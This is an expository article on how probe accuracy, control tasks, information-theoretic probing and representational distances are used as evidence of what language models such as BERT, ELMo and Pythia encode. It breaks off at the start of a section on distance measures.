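# Probe accuracy and representation distance as evidence of what language models encode

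## What it means to say that a model encodes a property

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict words from the words around them. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, which researchers study to find out what the model has learned about grammar or meaning. They mostly use two measurements. In the first, they train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from the numbers, and report how often it is right. In the second, they calculate the distances between the lists and check whether items that share the property are closer together than items that do not. Papers tend to describe a good result on either measurement by saying that the model "encodes" the property. That word can mean several different things, and a result that supports one of these claims can leave the others unresolved.

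### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model receives text as a sequence of tokens. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer ones are split into pieces that need not match any unit a linguist would recognise. For example, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives a fuller walk-through, mainly using Pythia-70M, a small open model with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. In that model, "The man I saw yesterday" is five tokens long.

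The model first replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers that it looks up in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment to every token's vector and adds it to that vector. Part of the adjustment comes from the vectors of other tokens, through a mechanism called attention. Pythia-70M has six layers, and BERT, a 2018 Google model that much of the probing literature studies, has twelve. A hidden state is the vector that a model holds for one token at one layer, so five tokens and six layers give thirty hidden states, not counting the five vectors from the table.

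A hidden state has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, 768 in BERT, and several thousand in large current models. Treating these numbers as coordinates makes each hidden state a point in a space with that many dimensions. Linear probes depend on a weighted sum of a point's coordinates, which measures how far the point lies along a chosen direction. Similarity measures depend on the distance between two points. Both operations work in this space as they do in two dimensions.

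Inspecting the coordinates one at a time is less informative. Solinsky and Pakhomov illustrate why with an imaginary three-dimensional network that represents "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and a third concept as (0, 0, 1). If the network has only linear steps, one can rewrite it so that "noun" becomes (0.5, −3, 2), "singular" becomes (1.5, 7, 4) and the third concept becomes (6, −2.5, 1), and its output stays the same. Real networks also have non-linear steps, which push some, but not all, of the meaning back towards single coordinates.

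### Singular and plural, tested twice

English grammatical number is a convenient test case. We can ask whether the hidden state of a noun encodes whether it is singular or plural, and check any finding against the model's behaviour, because a model needs the number of "dogs" to continue "The dogs in the park" with "are" rather than "is".

To test with a probe whether a model encodes grammatical number, researchers run many sentences through the model, save the hidden state of each noun at one layer, and label it singular or plural. They fit the probe to part of this data without changing the model, then score it on the rest. *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), a paper on syntax and neural language models, writes the set-up as two equations. The model $M$ turns an input word $x$ into a hidden state, $\mathbf{h} = M(x)$, and the probe $f_A$ turns that hidden state into a label for the property $A$,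 $y = f_A(\mathbf{h})$. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues ran the test on BERT in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), using a linear probe and sentences from Wikipedia. At every layer, the probe removed nearly all the uncertainty about whether a noun was singular or plural.

The distance test uses the same saved hidden states but fits nothing to them. Researchers measure the distance between every pair of nouns and check whether two nouns of the same number tend to lie closer together than a plural and a singular. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), the score is the correlation between two tables. One lists the measured distance for each pair of nouns, and the other lists the distance the hypothesis predicts, such as 0 where the nouns agree in number and 1 where they differ. *Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) applied a version of this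 design to models of speech, with predictions based on whether two short stretches of sound belonged to the same phoneme.

"Dog" and "dogs" are different tokens with different starting vectors, so a noun's number can be available before the first layer, which matters for both tests. Lasri and colleagues found this in BERT's nouns. The model has to get number from the context only for words like "deer", which have the same form in the singular and plural. When the researchers hid the verb behind a blank, by contrast, the vector at that position carried no information about number at the start, and the information built up over the first seven layers. A near-perfect score on the noun may therefore reflect little more than the identity of the word. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, raise the same concern about parts of speech, because many words occur almost exclusively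 as one part of speech and a probe can predict the category by recognising the word.

### Four claims in one verb

Someone who writes that BERT encodes number in its nouns may have any of these in mind.

| Claim | What it means for a noun such as "dogs" | What addresses it directly |
|---|---|---|
| The property is decodable | A stated kind of probe predicts number from held-out hidden states, above a stated baseline | Probe accuracy |
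| The property organises the distances | Nouns with the same number lie closer together than nouns that differ in number | Distances between hidden states, including RSA |
| Training put it there | The result shrinks or vanishes in a model of the same architecture with random weights | Either measurement, taken again on the untrained model |
| The model uses it | Altering number in the hidden state alters the verb that the model predicts | Neither measurement; it takes an intervention on the hidden state |

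Showing that a probe can decode a property establishes only that the information is available, not how much of the hidden state it accounts for. A probe could accurately read grammatical number from a single one of BERT's 768 directions even if the distances between nouns depended almost entirely on topic and word meaning. On wav2vec2, a speech model, Shen and colleagues' probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer, but they decline to infer that speaker identity matters more to the hidden states. Distances are better evidence of how much a property matters, because a distinction that barely changes the hidden states also barely changes the distances between them. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the table of distances as a record of which distinctions a representation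 emphasises and which it plays down.

A probe can succeed even on a network with random weights, because such a network still assigns every token its own vector. A probe trained on "dogs" with the label "plural" can therefore recognise "dogs" when it appears again. For one of their speech models, Chrupała and colleagues found that a probe reading single moments of sound did only slightly better on the trained network than on a version with random weights. None of the earlier phoneme studies they reviewed had reported that comparison. Solinsky and Pakhomov found something similar in Pythia-70M using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a hidden state as a short list of features. The autoencoders captured about the same share of the variation in the hidden states before and after Pythia was trained, which suggests that regularities in the text show up in hidden states whether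 or not the model has learned anything.

It also helps to say which stage of training led the model to encode the property. A model often starts with word vectors learned in earlier training on other text, and only then learns the task under study. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) examined models for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The pretrained word vectors contributed considerably to encoding the properties that probes recovered, more than training on the inference task did.

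Lasri and colleagues distinguish a functional encoding, which the model relies on for its predictions, from a spurious one, which a probe can read but the model may ignore. When they erased the information about number that a linear probe could find in BERT's representations of nouns, BERT became worse at choosing the verb form, but only if they erased it in the first eight layers. A probe could still read the noun's number almost perfectly in the last four layers, as well as it could in the earlier ones, but erasing it there did no harm, presumably because the information had already reached the verb's position.

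Solinsky and Pakhomov could make Pythia-70M produce singular verbs by removing certain plural features from the subject noun. The model also marked plural nouns with other features that had no effect on the verb. Information like this, which is present in the hidden states but plays no causal part in the response, is an inert representation. Inert representations can arise even when a property is useless to the model. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* reports that models trained on synthetic tasks encoded properties well above chance even though those properties appeared in the data only as random noise.

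Lasri and colleagues state that a model cannot use information that its hidden states do not contain. This applies to information in any form, so a linear probe's failure to find a property does not show that the model has nothing to use. The hidden states could contain the property in a form that a weighted sum misses.

### Two meanings of solving the task

The phrase "solves the task" causes much confusion in this literature because it can refer to two tasks. The probe labels nouns as singular or plural, while the model predicts words, which includes choosing "are" after "The dogs in the park".

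A flexible probe may solve its labelling task by itself, either by memorising which words had which label in its training examples or by picking up an irrelevant pattern that happens to correlate with the labels. Millière lists this as a reason why high accuracy need not reflect anything the model has learned. In the running example, the probe would in effect memorise a list of plural nouns and use the hidden state only to identify the word. One way to check for this is to compare the probe's accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on arbitrary ones.

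The other possibility is that the probe only reads out information already in the representation, but the model doesn't use that information for its own task. No check on the probe can detect this. For example, a linear probe that passes every control could still be reading a noun's grammatical number from BERT's twelfth layer, where it no longer affects the verb.

A model's success at its own task does not establish what its hidden states encode either. *Schrödinger's Tree* distinguishes a model's behaviour, the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, from its representations, the vectors it computes between input and output. A model that reliably picks "are" for plural subjects must have information about the subject's number, but its choice of verb does not show which hidden states carry that information or in what form.

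### Where the two practices came from

The name "diagnostic classifier" comes from Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to work out sums written in words, such as "ten minus (five plus three)". The hidden state had only 15 numbers, few enough to plot, but the plots were hard to interpret. One cell seemed to change sharply whenever the sum switched from addition to subtraction, but they could not easily tell whether the network was keeping track of the switch.

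Hupkes and colleagues wrote down two procedures the network might be following. It could keep a running total from left to right, or it could work out each bracket separately and store the results. The two procedures give different numbers at most points in a sum. After the "3" in 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), for example, the running total is 6 and the value inside the current bracket is −1. Hupkes and colleagues trained a linear model to predict each series of numbers from the hidden states. They chose a linear model so that it would read out information rather than do the arithmetic itself. Across 5,000 sums of nine numbers each, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running totals and at 0.52 with the bracket values.

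They took high accuracy as a sign that the network *computes* the information, which is a stronger claim than that the information can be decoded. Their design gave the inference some support, since the same kind of probe on the same network fitted one hypothesis much better than its rival. A single accuracy figure for noun number provides no such comparison. Similarly, as Millière notes, neuroscientists train classifiers to tell from brain activity which stimulus a person received.

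RSA came from neuroscience more directly. *Representational maps in the brain*, a review, traces its roots to psychological studies of similarity and to recordings from single neurons. In an early brain-imaging study, Edelman and colleagues mapped how activity in the human visual cortex grouped different objects. According to *Examining Similarity Structure*, a review of such methods, the arrangement closely matched people's own judgements of similarity. Kriegeskorte and coworkers then used RSA to compare human brain scans with recordings from neurons in monkeys. Researchers cannot match a scan to a set of neurons point by point, but they can compare the tables of distances computed from each. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* likens this to comparing the layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, which differ in size but can still be compared by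 how their parts are arranged. Researchers can use the same method to compare a model's hidden states with something that is not a vector, such as a syntax tree or a list of singulars and plurals.

Researchers who measure both probe accuracy and representation distance in a language model usually hope the results will agree, and Shen and colleagues observe that similarity analyses often do corroborate probing results. Agreement is useful because the methods have different weaknesses. A probe has trained parameters, so it might have learned the labels by itself. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) in its basic form has no trained parameters, so it cannot have learned them, but every direction in the hidden state can contribute to its distances, including directions unrelated to grammatical number. If a probe for number is accurate and plurals also lie near other plurals, it is less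 likely that the probe's training alone explains its accuracy.

The two measurements use the same hidden states, sentences and labels. Suppose the plural nouns in a test set mostly name people and the singular ones mostly name objects. A probe could then score well by separating people from objects, and the distances would group the nouns in the same way, without either result depending on grammatical number. Agreement between the two methods is therefore stronger evidence when their errors are more independent. It gives no direct evidence about whether the model uses the noun's number when it picks a verb, because both methods compare recorded hidden states with labels or predictions and change nothing inside the model. Millière classes both as correlational.

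## What probe accuracy measures, and what the probe learns by itself

A probe's accuracy depends partly on the hidden states and partly on what the probe learned in training. Researchers usually want to know only about the hidden states, so much of the research on probing since 2019 has focused on separating the two. The methods differ in the kinds of learning they can detect.

### Training and scoring a probe

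The basic procedure, described earlier for the number of nouns, varies little between studies. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied it to 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. They wanted to find where each model encodes a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the dictionary word that "walk" and "walked" share. They froze each model and took the hidden state of each target word, using the last token if the word was split into several. They chose the probe's settings on a validation set, which they kept apart from the training and test sets. They trained a separate probe for each layer, which gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

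For a property with two values, the usual linear probe is logistic regression. It turns a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ into a probability:

$$P(\text{plural} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{w}$ has one weight for each dimension of the hidden state, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts both to make the correct labels of the training examples as probable as possible. The probe predicts "plural" when $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b$ is above zero, so the boundary between the two classes is flat, like a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. For a property with more than two values, the probe has a weight vector for each label and predicts the label with the largest sum. Li and Subramani used ridge regression, a closely related method that fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on large weights. It has an exact solution,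 so it needs no gradual training.

The usual non-linear probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network of the form $\text{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1\mathbf{h}))$. The matrix $W_1$ computes several weighted sums, called hidden units, $g$ sets the negative ones to zero, and $W_2$ combines the results into scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. An MLP can separate classes with a curved boundary, so it could detect, for example, a property that holds when exactly one of two dimensions is high, which no single weighted sum can do. Li and Subramani used 64 hidden units, while earlier studies often used several hundred or a thousand.

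### Forty sentences in 2,048 dimensions

Accuracy on the training set is worthless as evidence when the hidden states have more dimensions than the researcher has examples. To see why, take $n$ hidden states with $d$ dimensions each, add a 1 to the end of every one, and stack them as the rows of a matrix $\tilde{H}$ with $n$ rows and $d+1$ columns. Write the labels as a list $\mathbf{y}$ of $+1$s and $-1$s. A linear probe fits every label perfectly if some choice of weights satisfies

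$$\tilde{H}\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{w}\\ b\end{pmatrix} = \mathbf{y}$$

When $n$ is no larger than $d+1$ and the rows are linearly independent, this equation has a solution for any $\mathbf{y}$. "General position" here means that the rows are independent, which fails only if the points line up in some special way. A flat boundary can therefore split up to $d+1$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions under any labelling. In two dimensions, a straight line can do this for three points that do not all lie on one line. It cannot do this for four points. For example, no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

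Suppose a researcher has 40 sentences, half with a singular subject and half with a plural one, and a model whose hidden states have 2,048 numbers. The matrix has 40 rows and 2,049 columns. There are $2^{40}$ ways to label the sentences, about 1.1 trillion, and a linear probe can fit every one of them perfectly. For any labelling, the weights can still vary in 2,009 dimensions while solving the equation exactly. Training accuracy would therefore be 100% whether the labels were real or assigned by coin toss. The researcher would need more than 2,049 sentences before there could be a labelling that the probe couldn't fit.

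Held-out sentences solve this problem, but with only 40 sentences, few can be held out. If the researcher trains on 30 and tests on 10, a probe for coin-toss labels gets five right on average, but it gets eight or more right 5.5% of the time. A researcher who probes every layer of a 16-layer model and reports the best one would have a 59% chance of reporting eight or more if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real chance is lower, but still more than 5.5%.

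### Baselines and shuffled labels

A held-out score also needs a baseline, and chance is often the wrong one. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested probes on coreference, which is whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Guessing at random between the two possible answers gives 50%, but always giving the more common answer scored 78.33% on their data. This second figure is the majority baseline. An MLP probe on GPT-2 reached 87.05%, which is 37 points above chance but fewer than nine above the majority baseline.

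A label-permutation test finds out how high a score could climb by luck. The researcher shuffles the labels among the items, refits the probe, scores it again, and repeats this many times. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for signs that a model saw benchmark questions during training, computes the p-value from $B$ shuffles as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T\}}{1 + B}$$

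where $T$ is the score with the real labels and $T^{(b)}$ the score with the $b$-th shuffle. The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements, so $\hat{p}$ can never be zero. With 200 shuffles the smallest possible value is 1/201, or about 0.005. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the probes on all five of the representations under study reached exactly that floor. A result at the floor means that no shuffle did as well as the real labels. It does not rank the five against each other.

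For each shuffle of the labels, the researcher has to repeat every choice that depended on them. If the reported result comes from the best of 16 layers, it has to be compared with the best of 16 layers in each shuffle. Where the study had tuned the strength of the penalty on the weights, *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) repeats the tuning in each of 1,000 permutations. It also relabels related items together, so that the shuffled data keep the grouping of the real data. Refitting takes little compute with ridge regression, because the held-out predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, and the researcher has to compute that matrix only once. Logistic regression doesn't have this shortcut, so the researcher has to fit the probe again for each shuffle.

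A small p-value shows that the hidden states predict the labels better than chance, but not how they do so. Suppose a probe for grammatical number has only memorised which words had the label "plural". Shuffling the labels token by token gives "dogs" the label "plural" in one sentence and "singular" in the next, which leaves no consistent word labels to memorise. The probe's score therefore drops sharply on the shuffled labels, and the memorising probe easily passes the test. Detecting memorisation requires giving each word a random label that stays the same every time the word appears.

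### The control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built such labels for part-of-speech tagging. Their data, the Penn Treebank, has 45 tags, including separate ones for singular nouns, plural nouns and different verb forms. For the control task, they assigned a random tag to each word type (each distinct word), drawing common tags more often than rare ones to match the real data. If "dog" gets the tag "past-tense verb", every "dog" in the training and test sentences has that label, whatever its context.

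The control task has the same inputs and the same 45 possible outputs as the real one, but its labels have nothing to do with grammar. A probe can beat guessing only by identifying the word that produced the hidden state and using the label it stored for that word during training. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on control tags. The table gives their results on the first contextual layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018.

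| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, weight matrix restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes have almost the same accuracy on the real tags, but differ by nearly 30 points on the control tags, which are arbitrary. A large MLP learns the control tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo has organised words by part of speech. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12 points on the control task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was then the most popular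 way to constrain a probe, but it did not help the MLPs on this task.

Even the linear probe learns 71.2% of the arbitrary labels, so a linear probe on these hidden states could get a large share of the tags right from memory. But the probe trained on real tags may instead have learned an easier rule that doesn't require storing individual words.

Selectivity is a less useful guide for choosing a probe when the more accurate probe is also the less selective one. Hewitt and Liang's second task was to find, for each word, the word it depends on in the sentence's syntax tree. For the control version, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. A bilinear probe, which is the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A one-layer MLP scored 92.3% and 93.0%, a selectivity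 of −0.7. The MLP's extra accuracy on the real task could come from syntactic information that the bilinear probe cannot extract, or from the MLP's greater capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang allow that one might still prefer an MLP for this task, tuned for selectivity.

Another way to stop a probe from relying on memorised words is to split the data by word type, so that no word in the test set appears in the training set. A probe for number, for example, would train on words like "dogs" and "table" and be tested on words like "cats" and "chair". Hewitt and Liang point out that control accuracy cannot exceed the share of test tokens whose type occurred in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Under a split by type that share is zero, and the random label of "cats" is independent of every label in the training set, so control accuracy falls to chance. Memorised words cannot raise the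 real score either.

Splitting the vocabulary between training and test changes the probe's accuracy on the real task, while a control task provides a second accuracy to compare with it. The split is the stricter of the two, but it suits some properties better than others. English has thousands of nouns to divide, but only a handful of words such as "the" and "a", and a probe trained without them has little basis for labeling them. The split also doesn't remove cues that different words share. If hidden states keep a trace of the final "-s", a probe can use it on words that weren't in its training data.

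### Information and ease of extraction

Hewitt and Liang framed their work around a question: does high accuracy show that the representation encodes linguistic structure, or has the probe just learned the task? Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call this a false dichotomy. If probing is supposed to measure how much information a hidden state contains about a property, they argue, the quantity to estimate is the mutual information between the two:

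$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $T$ is the label, $R$ is the hidden state, $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the hidden state, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Apart from sampling error, a probe can underestimate the difference $H(T) - H(T \mid R)$ but not overestimate it, because any flaw in the probe raises its estimate of the remaining uncertainty. The most accurate probe therefore gives the best estimate, so on this view there is no reason to prefer a simple one.

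The model computes $R$ from the sentence $S$ alone, so $R$ cannot contain more information about $T$ than $S$ does. This is the data-processing inequality, $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that no two words in context ever produce exactly the same hidden state, which is a mild assumption for vectors of several hundred real numbers if one ignores the limited precision of computers. Someone with unlimited resources could then look up the original sentence from the hidden state, so the two quantities are equal. BERT's hidden states therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the text does. We know this before running any probe, and the argument also holds for a network with random weights, as long as its hidden states are all different.

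Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word type one fixed vector regardless of context, on part-of-speech tags in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a tag was 3.61 bits without either representation, 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. But BERT left less uncertainty than fastText in only five of the languages, and in Turkish it left more, 0.36 bits against 0.23. In theory BERT cannot leave more uncertainty, because its hidden state determines the word and so must be at least as informative as a vector for the word alone. The researchers attribute the result to the difficulty of learning the relevant functions from a finite training set. Even the best of 50 trained MLPs failed to extract some of the information in BERT's hidden states.

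That leaves ease of extraction for a probe to measure. A sentence stored as a string of letters also contains its syntax, but a weighted sum can't extract it. A linear probe's success shows that the model has put the property into a form that simple operations can extract, and later layers are partly made of such operations. Pimentel and colleagues recommend studying ease of extraction and say it needs a rigorous definition, but they do not offer one.

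Pimentel and colleagues also object to the design of control tasks. The best possible probe for a control task is a lookup table that returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most frequent label for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although remembering individual words is part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP often labelled names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, a mistake the linear probe made less often. They suspected that the MLP was combining separate traces of "plural" and "proper noun" that ELMo itself had not combined. Pimentel and colleagues conclude instead that one should use a better probe, which would make fewer mistakes. They are right if the question is what someone could infer from the hidden state. But a probe that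 builds its own combinations makes it harder to tell what form the model has given the information, a question their theorem leaves open.

### Counting the bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure ease of extraction. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states of a data set, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. The easier the labels are to predict from the hidden states, the fewer bits she needs. The number of bits she sends, called the description length, replaces accuracy as the probe's score.

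Their online code works in rounds. Alice and Bob first agree on the type of probe, the training procedure and the random seeds. Alice sends the labels of the first 0.1% of the data without any compression, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on that data. Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block, in which a label that the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. A confident correct prediction at 0.99 costs 0.014 bits, while a label to which the probe gave only 0.01 costs 6.6. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on, roughly doubling the data each time, until the last block takes them from 50% to 100%. The total is

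$$L = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{b=2}^{m} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } b} \log_2 q_{b-1}(y_j \mid \mathbf{h}_j)$$

where $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $m$ is the number of blocks, and $q_{b-1}(y_j \mid \mathbf{h}_j)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$ gives to the correct label $y_j$ of hidden state $\mathbf{h}_j$. Nobody has to send anything. The researcher trains the probe on ever larger portions of the data and adds up its losses on the portion that comes next.

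A probe that needs a lot of data before it predicts well accumulates a large loss in the early rounds, even if it is excellent by the end. This happens with arbitrary labels. After seeing that "dogs" and "tables" are plural nouns, a probe has a good chance of labeling "cats" correctly. Under a control task, it can only guess the label of "cats", or any other new word, the first time the word appears.

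Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with the two-layer MLP, which had a selectivity of about 4. Layer 0 is ELMo's input layer, which represents each word without its context. Encoding the 950,028 training labels without any learning would take a little over 5,000 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Online code, real / control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
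| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real tags. This makes sense because the real tag of a word like "love" depends on context and its random label does not. Yet the random labels take nearly twice as many bits to encode. At layer 1, a gap of under 6 points in accuracy corresponds to a fivefold difference in code length.

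Voita and Titov also tried a second method, the variational code, which includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights in the total and removes hidden units that add more bits than they save. Its totals were similar to those of the first method. At layer 1, it cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the control tags. Hewitt and Liang had found by trial and error that the real task needs only a small probe, whereas here training reduced the probe's size automatically.

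Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Across ten probe settings at layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Accuracy was higher at layer 1 than at layer 2 with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) but lower with another (97.38% against 97.48%), while code length ranked the layers in the same order both times. However, code length has no natural scale, so a figure of 96 kilobits is meaningful only when compared with another figure for the same labels, amount of data and type of probe.

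### What control accuracy depends on

In Voita and Titov's table, the code length of the control labels rises with depth, from 302 kilobits to 717. The probe and the labels are the same at every layer, so the increase must come from the representation. Li, Cotterell and Sachan use this as an objection to control tasks in *Probing via Prompting*. They describe control tasks as assuming that a representation cannot encode random labels, so that any success on them is due to the probe. If that were true, the same probe should do equally well on any representation.

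Li and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 and a copy of it with random weights. On control tags, an MLP probe scored 69.58% with the trained model and 45.71% with the random one, while logistic regression scored 48.75% and 35.76%. Their own method has no separate classifier. It adds 200 trainable vectors in front of the text and has the model itself produce the tag. Its accuracy on control tags dropped the most, from 74.48% to 7.66%. It had the worst selectivity of the three on the trained model, at 19.80 points against 24.43 for the MLP and 40.81 for logistic regression. But with the random model it scored 13.14% on the real tags, barely above the majority baseline of 12.58%, while the MLP reached 47.89%. Li and colleagues trust this second measure, accuracy on real tags with the random model, by which their method learned the least by itself.

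The numbers show that the assumption is wrong. To solve a control task, a probe has to recognise the word, and some representations make words easier to recognise than others. Hewitt and Liang relied on this themselves when they compared ELMo's layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), and they suggested that word identity was easier to read from layer 1.

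The argument that the random model is the better test is less convincing, at least for prompting. The 200 vectors work by steering GPT-2's own computations, and a network with random weights has no useful computations to steer. Prompting's failure on the random model therefore doesn't show that it learns little with a trained model, and its 74.48% accuracy on arbitrary labels shows that it can learn a great deal.

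So selectivity is a sound way to compare two probes on the same hidden states, where word identity is equally available to both, but a poor way to compare layers or models. In Li and Subramani's results for BERT, a linear probe's accuracy on inflection rose only from 93.4% at the first layer to 95.1% at the last, while its selectivity rose from 34.8 to 60.9 points. Nearly all of the rise in selectivity came from a drop in accuracy on the control labels, from about 59% to 34%. Over the same layers, the probe's accuracy at naming the lexeme fell from 85.8% to 50.7%. BERT's last layer encodes inflection only slightly better than its first, but word identity is much harder to recover from it.

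### How recent studies choose and control their probes

Linear probes have become the usual first choice. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives the common reasons for this. A non-linear probe might solve the task by itself, and in preliminary tests MLP probes raised accuracy without changing any conclusion. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses only linear probes on two Pythia models, and extends control tasks from classification to regression, where the probe predicts a number instead of a category.

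Other studies train both linear and MLP probes and treat a small gap in accuracy between them as a finding. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained probes to tell which of five languages a sentence was in, at all 268 layers of six models. They report that MLPs beat linear probes by less than a point on average, and conclude that the models encode language almost entirely linearly. The text gives the linear probes an average accuracy of 99.8%, but in the table the averages for individual models run from 85.5% to 96.2%, and for Chinese in GPT-OSS-20B the MLP was ahead by 8.5 points. A small gap is evidence about the shape of the boundary, but two probes that had both memorised the training items would also show a small gap, and Kim and Lee report no control task to rule this out.

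Li and Subramani used control labels for both probes, and the linear one was usually more selective, with Turkish as the main exception. Selectivity for inflection was mostly between 40 and 60 points. For lexemes it was close to zero, which they take to mean that the high accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations. But the design of the control task could by itself produce near-zero selectivity for lexemes. A word's form almost completely fixes its lexeme, since "walked" always belongs to "walk", and it also fixes the control label. A probe can do both tasks by recognising the word, so the difference in accuracy has to be small, however the model represents lexemes. They do acknowledge a different problem, that lexemes are harder to predict because there are so many of them.

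Researchers have also adapted control labels to test for shortcuts other than the words themselves. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed. Patches from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often than patches from late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the hidden states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between the hidden states and the labels. The study measures performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes scored higher than the second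 control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

"Selectivity" now refers to tests of different strength. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), models learn formal tasks such as tracking whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. The control swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs. On the parity task, control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached nearly 100%. This gap is much wider than Hewitt and Liang's, where accuracy was 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, but it isn't stronger evidence, because the swap leaves no stable pairing of item and label for a probe to memorise. Like a permutation test, it tests whether the score could be luck.

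A well-chosen control can still overturn a result. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) looked for answers in the hidden states of six models with up to 9 billion parameters, using MLP probes where simpler methods had found nothing. For questions about the colour of objects, the probes ranked the right answer in their top ten more than 82% of the time. Nadaf rejected all six of these results after applying the control task, because the probes were relying on how often each colour occurred as an answer.

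High selectivity does not establish that a representation encodes a property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the standard check and interprets a high value that way. Control labels are assigned to each word without regard to spelling, topic or anything else that words share, so they measure how well a probe can memorise words. A linear probe for grammatical number that relied entirely on traces of a final "-s" could therefore be just as selective as one that relied on number itself.

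## How distances between token representations are measured

The distance between two hidden states can be computed without training, but the result depends heavily on the formula, because each formula weights the dimensions differently. Two formulas can rank the same pairs of nouns in opposite orders.

### Three distances between two nouns

Most studies use one of three measures. For two hidden states $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, the cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and Mahalanobis distance are

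$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

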